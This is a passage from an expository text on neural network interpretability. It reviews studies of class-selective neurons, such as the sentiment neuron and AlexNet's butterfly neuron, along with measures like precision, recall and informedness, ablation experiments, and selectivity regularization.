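In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI reported a neuron more impressive than any of these. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network's only task was to predict the next byte of text, which is usually the next character.

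Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to judge from the network's 4,096 activations whether a text was positive or negative. They applied L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the classifier's weights and so drives many of them to zero. The classifier worked well with very few labelled examples, which suggested that only a few neurons mattered. One neuron contributed noticeably more than the others.

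They tested this neuron on film reviews from IMDB. Its activations at the end of the reviews formed two distinct humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. The single-neuron threshold was also more accurate than an established method trained directly on labelled reviews (91.87%), but less accurate than the best system at the time (94.09%).

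The comparison with image neurons is not quite fair, because the IMDB test only requires the neuron to separate two classes of equal size, positive and negative, rather than find one category among a thousand. Still, Le and colleagues' face neuron also had to make a single distinction, and it was wrong 18% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the sentiment neuron.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote text, which it did by repeatedly predicting the next character and adding it to the end. When they held the neuron at +1, the network wrote favourable reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, the reviews were mostly unfavourable, though some contained positive sentences. The researchers thought the positive sentences might appear because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as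 one-star reviews.

This intervention is stronger evidence than a recording because it shows that the neuron's activity influences the output. But it does not show that the network depends on the neuron. Radford and colleagues inferred from the 0.58-point gap that the neuron held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept. The gap does not establish this, because adding the other 4,095 neurons to the classifier would also improve it very little if they contained the same information. Researchers later addressed this possibility by removing the neuron.

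The finding also did not explain why sentiment had ended up in one neuron, which Radford and colleagues called an open question. They suggested that sentiment is very useful for predicting what a reviewer will write next, and that this type of recurrent network, which multiplies activations neuron by neuron, might be more likely to store a feature in a single neuron.

### Why precision and recall are both needed

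A neuron can fail as a detector by responding to things outside its category or by missing things inside it. Two measures capture these failures:

- Precision is the share of the pictures above a threshold that show the category.
- Recall is the share of the category's pictures that are above the threshold.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with a neuron that responds only to pets. Suppose there are six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three. Four labels for this neuron would score as follows:

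| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", since everything that activates the neuron fits both. Recall is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The IoU counts both kinds of error, so only the correct label scores 1.

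Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways to score a description of a neuron. They randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell as it should. Only five passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Judging a neuron only by the images that activate it most failed, as did the difference between its mean activation with and without the concept, which is essentially the numerator of the selectivity index. Network Dissection used IoU, so its formula was sound, and the objection to its counts is mainly about its cutoff.

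Agrawal and colleagues had already required both measures in 2014, when they looked for grandmother cells. They ranked pictures of objects by each neuron's activation and calculated average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall. A high value requires nearly all members of the class to rank above nearly everything else. For most of the 20 classes, precision soon fell as recall rose, even for the five best neurons. The few pictures that activated these neurons most did belong to the class, but finding even a modest share of the class meant including many pictures of other things.

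They then measured how many neurons a class needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. They trained new classifiers on only the top neuron, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on, until the performance reached a given share of what all 256 achieved. For the network trained only on ImageNet, some of the results were:

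| Class | Neurons for 50% of full performance | Neurons for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The typical figure of 30 to 40 neurons for 90% varies widely between classes. The closest thing to a grandmother cell was a person neuron, but even for people, the network needed 15 neurons to reach most of its full performance. No neuron came close to being dedicated to sofas. These numbers are somewhat approximate because Agrawal and colleagues tested only certain group sizes, and ranking neurons by weight does not necessarily find the smallest sufficient group.

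Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful neurons for each class and compared the lists. Any two classes shared few neurons, though related classes shared more, and the researchers saw this as more evidence for a distributed code. The small overlaps don't show that each class had its own separate set of neurons, because 20 lists of 50 make 1,000 places for only 256 neurons. The average neuron was on about four lists, so most lists must have shared neurons with others.

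Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the strongest activations matter. They replaced every positive activation with 1, so the classifier's input showed which neurons were active but not how strongly. This lowered the classifier's score from 74.1% to 73.7% in the last hidden layer and from 65.6% to 60.8% in the last convolutional layer. Top pictures and the selectivity index both depend on how strongly a neuron responds, but a classifier can apparently do mostly without that information.

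### The monarch butterfly neuron

Gale and colleagues applied many of these measures to the same AlexNet neurons. Their results for the butterfly neuron, in the first of the two fully connected layers, show how widely the measures can differ.

They tested the neuron on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Monarch butterflies appeared in 1,241 of these, or about one in 581. Of the 60 photographs that activated the neuron most, 59 showed monarchs, so its precision by the 2014 method was 0.98, far above the 75% cut-off. But those 59 were only 4.8% of the monarch photographs, so a threshold set just below the top 60 would miss the other 1,182.

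Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but lets in other pictures too. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of pictures from all other classes that fall below the threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron that responds at random scores 0. The butterfly neuron's best score was 0.82, which means that monarchs are usually above the threshold and other pictures are usually below it.

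It is nevertheless a poor detector, because monarchs are so rare. The neuron does not respond at all to 5.8% of monarchs, so recall cannot exceed 94.2%. Suppose a threshold has a recall of 94% and a specificity of 88%, which gives an informedness of 0.82. It catches 1,167 monarchs. But 12% of the other 720,295 pictures also exceed it, and 12% of that number is about 86,400. Only about one picture in 75 above the threshold shows a monarch. (Gale and colleagues' own figure is less than one in 100. Their rounded scores imply slightly more, but the conclusion is the same.)

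If half the pictures had shown monarchs, the same neuron with the same threshold would have been right 89% of the time. Researchers often test a neuron on equal numbers of pictures with and without the category, which hides this problem. The right mixture of pictures depends on the question. In their earlier study of simple networks, Gale and colleagues proposed testing a neuron on all the data that one can reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and accepted that experimenters have to decide what is reasonable. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, using all 1,000 seems fair.

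In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 4,096 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. So many neurons have a high index partly because they are silent for most pictures. The butterfly neuron, for example, had an activation of zero for about 83% of them. These zeros make a neuron's average response to other classes very low, so a moderate average for one class is enough for a high index.

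Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's pictures that activated a neuron more than any picture from outside the class. A true grandmother cell would score 100%. The best neuron in the three hidden layers they studied scored 8%. It too responded most strongly to monarchs, with an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97.

They then took the neuron that Network Dissection had scored highest for "bus" in each of three newer networks and tested it on ImageNet's school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. On average, buses activated all three neurons more than other pictures did, with selectivity indices of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.82. But the neurons' precisions were 0, 0.27 and 0.53, so none would have passed the 75% test from 2014. The neuron with a precision of 0 had no buses among its top pictures.

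Network Dissection's scores could still be correct, because it tested the neurons on the Broden dataset, which may contain few of the things in ImageNet that activate a "bus" neuron more than buses do.

### What people recognise in generated images

Gale and colleagues also tested the images that activation maximization produces. For each neuron, they used an image generator to make 100 images that excited it strongly, while keeping them realistic and varied, and arranged them in a panel. Five or six volunteers looked at each panel, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if they did.

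| Layer | Panels judged | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% |

People consistently saw an object for fewer than 5% of hidden neurons, compared with 59% of output neurons. For those output neurons, they named the correct object about 95% of the time. For the hidden neurons where they consistently saw an object, people usually agreed on what it was, but it seldom matched other measures of the neuron's preference.

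Everyone saw an object in the images for one neuron in the last convolutional layer, and the agreed label was "dogs". The photograph that activated this neuron most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". In that layer, no neuron with consistent images had a human label that matched the class with its highest average activation.

The contrast with 2014, when about 60% of neurons passed, is smaller than it looks because the tests differed. Zhou and colleagues showed workers real photographs and let them name any theme, including a colour or a pattern of lines. The Bristol volunteers had to answer no for colours, shapes and textures, so even a neuron that was highly selective for stripes would have failed.

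The images also have limits. About 40% of output neurons failed the test even though engineers assign each one to a class, so a neuron that fails may still have a preferred object. But the hidden neurons did far worse than the output neurons under the same conditions, and the images are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues admitted that how selective a neuron must be to count as an object detector is ultimately "a terminological point". On the strictest view, a detector responds to every member of its category and to nothing else. A more moderate standard requires that, at some threshold, the neuron detects most members of the category and most of the pictures it detects belong to the category. They thought someone might defend a lower standard, but that a score of 8% on their strict test was too low for a neuron to be called an object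 detector.

At least some of the dispute is about wording, because both sides have described similar neurons. Bau and colleagues' 2020 study of VGG-16 featured an airplane neuron with an IoU of 0.09. The network was never trained with "airplane" as a label. On ImageNet, a threshold on this neuron distinguished airliners and warplanes from other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it is unaffected by how rare airplanes are. The neuron's score corresponds to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1, or about 0.71, which is lower than the butterfly neuron's 0.82.

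By this measure, the neuron that Bau and colleagues called an airplane detector separates its category less well than the one that Gale and colleagues did not consider a butterfly detector. The airplane neuron had a harder task because its network was trained on scenes and the neuron was tested on a different set of pictures. But if the neuron had a recall and a specificity of 85.6% each, and airplanes appeared in two of every thousand pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that activated it above its threshold would show an airplane.

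The butterfly neuron might even have passed Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Network Dissection compares pixels, and this neuron has no feature map, but one can calculate the same ratio of intersection to union for whole pictures. If the neuron counts as active for its top 60 pictures, the intersection contains 59 pictures and the union 1,242, which gives a score of about 0.048.

However, if the standard is too low, a high count of selective neurons may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reported neurons selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in networks whose weights were still random, and a loose enough measure would count neurons like these.

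Calling a neuron a "butterfly detector" will probably also lead people to expect that later layers rely on it to recognise butterflies, which the measurements do not support. But a neuron that makes a poor detector can still provide useful evidence. In the worked example above, 94% of monarchs exceed the butterfly neuron's threshold, against 12% of other pictures, so a response multiplies the odds of a monarch by about eight, from roughly 1 in 580 to 1 in 74. If four neurons were equally informative and their errors were independent, responses from all four would raise the odds to more than 6 to 1 in favour of a monarch.

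Real neurons in the same layer probably make many of the same mistakes, so four might not be enough. But a network could recognise butterflies very well this way without any one neuron that could fairly be called a butterfly detector, and its accuracy might fall only slightly if one of those neurons stopped working.

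## Removing neurons from trained networks

AlexNet's monarch butterfly neuron is a poor detector, but the network might still recognise fewer monarchs without it. Measuring the neuron's responses more carefully cannot settle this. The direct test is to remove the neuron, a procedure called ablation. In an artificial network this takes a few lines of code and is reversible. In 2018 two teams used ablation to test whether class-selective neurons matter more than others, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

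### Choices in an ablation experiment

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that an "ablation study" in machine learning usually means removing a newly designed module to show that it was worth adding. In this section, ablation means silencing parts of a trained network to learn how it works.

To ablate a neuron, researchers fix its activation at one value for every picture, so it no longer carries information about the input. The usual value is zero, but some use the neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, averages 5, and reaches a neuron in the next layer through a weight of 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the next neuron's input sum by 8 to 12, which may take that sum far from any value that occurred in training. Setting the activation to 5 changes the sum by at most 2.

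Morcos and colleagues found that setting a neuron's output to zero did less damage than fixing it at its average, although zeros might be expected to do more. They tested this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and therefore used zeros throughout. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also used zeros, but found a few cases where the average was slightly less harmful. In a network with many classes, the choice matters less for very class-selective neurons, because they output almost nothing for most pictures and their average is already close to zero.

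Researchers can remove one neuron or many and measure the damage over all classes or class by class. This shows how much the existing network relied on the removed neurons, provided the network isn't retrained first. Researchers can also retrain the remaining neurons before measuring, to test whether they can compensate for the loss.

### Selectivity and damage in three networks

Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. They mainly wanted to know why some networks do well on new pictures while others only memorise the training set. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the training labels. They then removed neurons in random order and measured how accuracy fell.

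As neurons were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalized better seemed to rely less on individual neurons.

This was hard to reconcile with the attention researchers had paid to selective neurons. Morcos and colleagues therefore removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity index with the resulting increase in loss. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and a classifier's loss is lower when it assigns a higher probability to the correct class. They summarised the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if removing the more selective of any two neurons always raises the loss more, −1 if it always raises the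 loss less, and near 0 if there is no tendency either way.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, so selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the damage ranks. Removing many of the highly selective neurons had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

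Batch normalization had reduced the number of concepts that neurons matched in Network Dissection. Morcos and colleagues found that it also made neurons in their CIFAR-10 networks substantially less class-selective, although the average neuron carried more information about the classes overall. It also made the networks more robust to ablation. Since batch normalization generally helps networks, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that methods such as activation maximization "may be misleading".

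The evidence does not show that class selectivity harms networks. Batch normalization reduces selectivity, but it also changes much else about training, so its benefits may not come from the reduced selectivity. A neuron whose removal does little damage is dispensable, but not necessarily harmful.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes. This limitation matters most in the early layers, where the negative correlation arose. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by J. Ukita in which removing orientation-selective filters from early layers reduced accuracy more than removing unselective ones. An early neuron can apparently be important because of the feature it selects for, even if its class selectivity index is low.

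### The bed neuron

Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer network on ImageNet and on a version of Places with 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy across all test pictures from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

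The overall figure hides these losses because it is an average. Each class has 200 test pictures, so

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365

where each *d* is the drop for one class. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.10 points, which is roughly half of the overall drop. Without the neuron, the network classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly, out of 73,000 test pictures.

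Even if removing a neuron cut accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, overall accuracy across 365 classes would fall by only 0.27 percentage points (100 / 365). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would fall by 0.1 points.

Similarly, removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the 256 neurons in the layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each neuron inflates these figures, and some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop on youth hostels, though, because the removed neuron responded to beds, which are common in youth hostels.

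Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed neurons in groups. For each class, they removed the neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most, then repeated the step with the remaining neurons. On average, removing five neurons lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing neurons at random made a negligible difference.

### How both papers can be right

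Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that a neuron's class selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but they disputed the inference that selective neurons are therefore unimportant.

Suppose a network is tested on 365 classes of equal size. Removing neuron A lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes, and removing neuron B lowers it by 1 point on each of 40 classes. Either removal lowers overall accuracy by 40 / 365, or about 0.11 points, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show that neuron A is vital to two classes.

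This explains the ImageNet result better than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. Those two datasets have only ten classes each, so if removing a neuron lowered accuracy on one class by 23 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Many selective neurons in the MNIST network had almost no effect when removed, so they were probably not very important even for recognizing their preferred digits.

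Researchers also disagree somewhat about how strongly a neuron's selectivity is related to its importance to individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues called selectivity a reasonably good predictor. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the magnitude of the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class when the neuron was removed at about 0.22, which they considered significant but fairly weak. They noted that some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

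A neuron's selectivity is a fair guide to which class its removal will hurt most, but a much poorer guide to how badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes. They used neurons from three networks for training and neurons from two others for testing. The classifier was correct for 38% of the test neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

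### Ski resorts and snow

Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2020 on the VGG-16 scene network that contained the airplane neuron. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all other scenes, in a test where guessing scores 50%. They ranked the neurons on training pictures and measured the damage on different ones, so a neuron could not score well just because of chance errors in one set of pictures. For ski resorts the results were:

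| Neurons removed from the last convolutional layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four neurons lowered the ski resort score to 64.0%. Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered the score for that class to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

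However, none of the top four was a ski resort neuron. They responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in many other scenes. The drop in overall accuracy suggests that other classes needed the top 20 as well. If every class has the same number of test pictures, a drop of 0.7 points over 365 classes adds up to about 256 points of class accuracy. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so the other classes must have lost more than 100 points between them.

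Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes, while neurons important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This is good evidence that the network relied on object-selective neurons, but weaker evidence that each class has its own neurons.

Researchers also found object-related neurons in image generators. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 neurons associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree pixels. The network then drew the parts of buildings that the trees would have hidden.

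### Comparing neurons within one layer

Class selectivity tends to increase from layer to layer, while the damage from removing a neuron tends to decrease. Amjad and colleagues showed that combining neurons from different layers in one analysis can therefore reverse the relationship found within each layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points respectively. Two neurons in a later layer have scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6.

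Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, averaging their results over 35 or 50 networks for each set-up. They measured class selectivity by how far a neuron's responses to one class differed from its responses overall. Removing single neurons often had too little effect to be informative, so they ranked the neurons and removed them in groups, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking. Ranking neurons across all layers predicted the damage from removal poorly. Within a layer, removing the most selective neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones.

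This cannot fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found none in the later layers. Batch normalization may account for some of the difference. Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found a different result within single layers. In AlexNet's two layers of 4,096 neurons, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in the first and −0.09 in the second. In the matching layers of VGG-19, a larger classifier, it was −0.32 and −0.10. In the first AlexNet layer, they found 597 neurons with above-median selectivity whose removal slightly improved the network's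 overall loss. Removing one of these typically made performance worse on the neuron's preferred category and better on the others, as with the bed neuron but on a much smaller scale.

Kanda and colleagues called a neuron selective if its index was above the median, which was about 0.90, so a neuron they called "non-selective" could still strongly prefer one category. Their example of a non-selective neuron had an index of 0.71, which means its average response to its preferred category was about six times its average response to the rest. They acknowledged that "relatively non-selective" might be a better term. They used only the five pictures from each category that the network handled best, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

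When Kanda and colleagues removed many neurons at once, networks that kept a mixture of more and less selective neurons outperformed those that kept only one kind. Selective neurons may therefore be useful as a group even if removing almost any one of them does little harm.

### Other predictors of importance

Experiments on a very small network show that one neuron can matter to many classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, which reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing one first-layer neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points overall and by more than 80 points each on 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on 1s, which is roughly the drop expected if the network could no longer recognize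 one digit out of ten.

The neuron that mattered mainly for 1s was easier to describe, but the network as a whole depended on it much less. Removing some neurons also improved accuracy on a class. Removing one lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggested that training had traded errors on a few 5s for correct answers on many other digits.

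In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues looked for important neurons in translation networks without asking what the neurons responded to. They trained several networks separately and ranked each neuron by how closely its activity matched that of a neuron in another network. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which compares a translation with human ones. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points.

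They also ranked neurons by how useful each was for identifying parts of speech or word meanings. Removing neurons in that order did less damage, so the neurons most informative about a linguistic category were not the ones that translation depended on most. A couple of neurons supplied most of the signal for the months of the year, while information about nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen.

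Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of a neuron's absolute weights also predicted how much removing it would damage overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues had found that this sum was unrelated to class selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in their CIFAR-10 network. Some neurons clearly matter more than others, but class selectivity is not a good way to find them.

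### Removing the sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron looked like the best candidate for a neuron that a network could not do without, but the other neurons might have contained the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with and without it. On two of their four sets of reviews, the accuracies were:

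| Neurons available to the classifier | Short film reviews (SST) | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by half a point on the long reviews and did not lower it on the short ones. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the short reviews, each using 100 neurons chosen at random. Most of these were more accurate than a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. Having 100 neurons instead of one gave them an advantage, but the result shows that other neurons also held a meaningful amount of information about sentiment.

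They trained a new classifier each time, so the experiment does not show how much the original network relied on the neuron. A new classifier can learn to use signals that an existing one had ignored. They also did not measure how well the original network predicted the next character without the neuron.

The measured effect of removing neurons can depend heavily on whether the classifier that reads them is retrained. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the parts of speech of English words from a translation network's neurons, and it was 93.5% accurate. When they silenced all but the least useful 10% of the neurons, accuracy fell to 15.8%. A new classifier trained on that same 10% reached 80.6%.

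*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a direction associated with sentiment from the activity of three language models, then tested a sentiment classifier trained on the intact activity, without retraining it. The classifier became less accurate, but removing random directions of the same size did not reduce its accuracy. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a classifier can depend on one signal even when a new classifier could use others.

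### Targeted effects in audio and language models

Ablations from 2026 had some quite specific effects outside image recognition. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* identified 22 neurons in an audio model that were specific to both angry and happy speech. Silencing them made a classifier worse at recognising those two emotions and changed its results for the others only slightly. Silencing 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects.

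The result was less straightforward in the same study's music test, where silencing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop. The researchers suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons. Silencing random neurons changed nothing, so the chosen neurons had some influence, but not the kind one would predict from their preferences.

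Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as a financial bank and a river bank. They silenced groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2, a small language model, by setting each neuron to its average value. They then measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Over 53 words, the average changes were:

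| Neurons silenced | Sentences using sense A | Sentences using sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Responding alike to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result is convincing for sense B but less so for sense A, where silencing random neurons produced a slightly larger change, though in the opposite direction. Silencing selective neurons changed the output of the smaller models three to five times as much as silencing the comparison groups did, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters. All the absolute changes in output were small.

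In other cases, selective neurons have had little influence. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a model that reconstructs missing parts of pictures and found 36 neurons selective for speckle, a kind of grainy corruption. Restoring the activity of these neurons alone did not improve the reconstruction.

### How redundancy hides importance

If a network has two identical neurons selective for beds, someone who removes only one at a time could conclude that neither matters, even if removing both would severely harm the network's performance.

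Meyes and colleagues found that removing certain pairs of neurons from their digit network did more damage than the two separate removals added together. Amjad and colleagues found a more extreme case in the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, which had 500 neurons. They had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

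Components larger than neurons can also be redundant. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found that removing certain components of transformer networks one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8%.

The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer's input, from models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some answers, and 85.5% of those did not change when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. A harmless removal is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, unless the experimenter also removes others that might be compensating for it.

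Neurons can also be useful only in combination, like the mixed cells in the lever-pressing example. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons that each carry no information about the class, though together they determine it completely. Neither neuron's importance would show up in the selectivity index, but it would if either one were removed.

Retraining a network after removing neurons often shows that it had spare capacity. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed a random quarter of the filters from an important layer of VGG-19, retraining the network after each round. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the network recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its top five guesses).

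But retraining may not always restore the lost accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed neurons from three image classifiers according to the size of their weights. After losing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, two of the networks stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, even after 20 more passes through the training data. Both recovered when neurons in any other weight range were removed.

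Ablation can also exaggerate importance. Fixing a neuron at a value that is very unusual for it may disrupt later layers whether or not they depended on the neuron's information. Silencing the same number of random neurons is a useful but imperfect check, because the neurons being tested may be more active than the random ones, in which case removing them would disturb the network more.

### What a network had to learn

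An ablation experiment removes neurons from a network that has already been trained. Training adjusted the weights of the later layers to use the bed neuron's output, so removing that neuron might harm the recognition of bedrooms even if another network could have recognised them equally well by combining several weaker signals.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that adding batch normalization to AlexNet made individual classes less dependent on single neurons and left overall accuracy about the same. Using 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer reduced this dependence much further, but it also lowered accuracy by 2 points and made classes depend more on single neurons in the layer below.

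Both techniques changed many things besides selectivity, so they cannot show whether a network needs to develop class-selective neurons. Testing this requires changing selectivity directly during training.

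## Training networks with less or more selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need to develop class-selective neurons by changing the training objective to penalise or reward selectivity. Networks with much less selectivity than usual classified pictures about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. A later study found that suppressing selectivity does the most harm at the very start of training, which may help explain why networks develop it.

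### The selectivity regularizer

The usual loss for a classifier is called the cross-entropy. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to it:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity)

Mean selectivity is the average selectivity index of the neurons in the convolutional layers. The added term is a regularizer, and α controls its direction and strength. A negative α makes selectivity increase the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α has the opposite effect. If α is zero, training is the same as usual.

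Later layers have more neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index within each layer before averaging across layers. Suppose one layer has two neurons with indices of 0.2 and 0.4, and the next has four with 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The layer averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so the mean selectivity is 0.45. The regularizer adds 0.45 to the loss when α = −1 and subtracts 0.45 when α = 1.

Backpropagation can reduce this term the same way it reduces errors, because the index changes smoothly as the weights change. The index depends on class averages, so it cannot be calculated from a single picture. Leavitt and Morcos recalculated it for each batch of training pictures. In their largest experiment, a batch had 4,096 pictures, or about 20 from each class.

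The researchers trained ResNet18, which has 18 layers, on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. ResNets are convolutional networks with "skip connections" that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. For each setting of α, the researchers trained 20 copies from different random starting weights.

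### How little selectivity is enough

If networks need class-selective neurons, a negative α should reduce accuracy. If selectivity is only a by-product, accuracy should stay the same, and if selectivity is harmful, accuracy should rise. The results were mostly of the last two kinds:

| Network and dataset | Usual mean index | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
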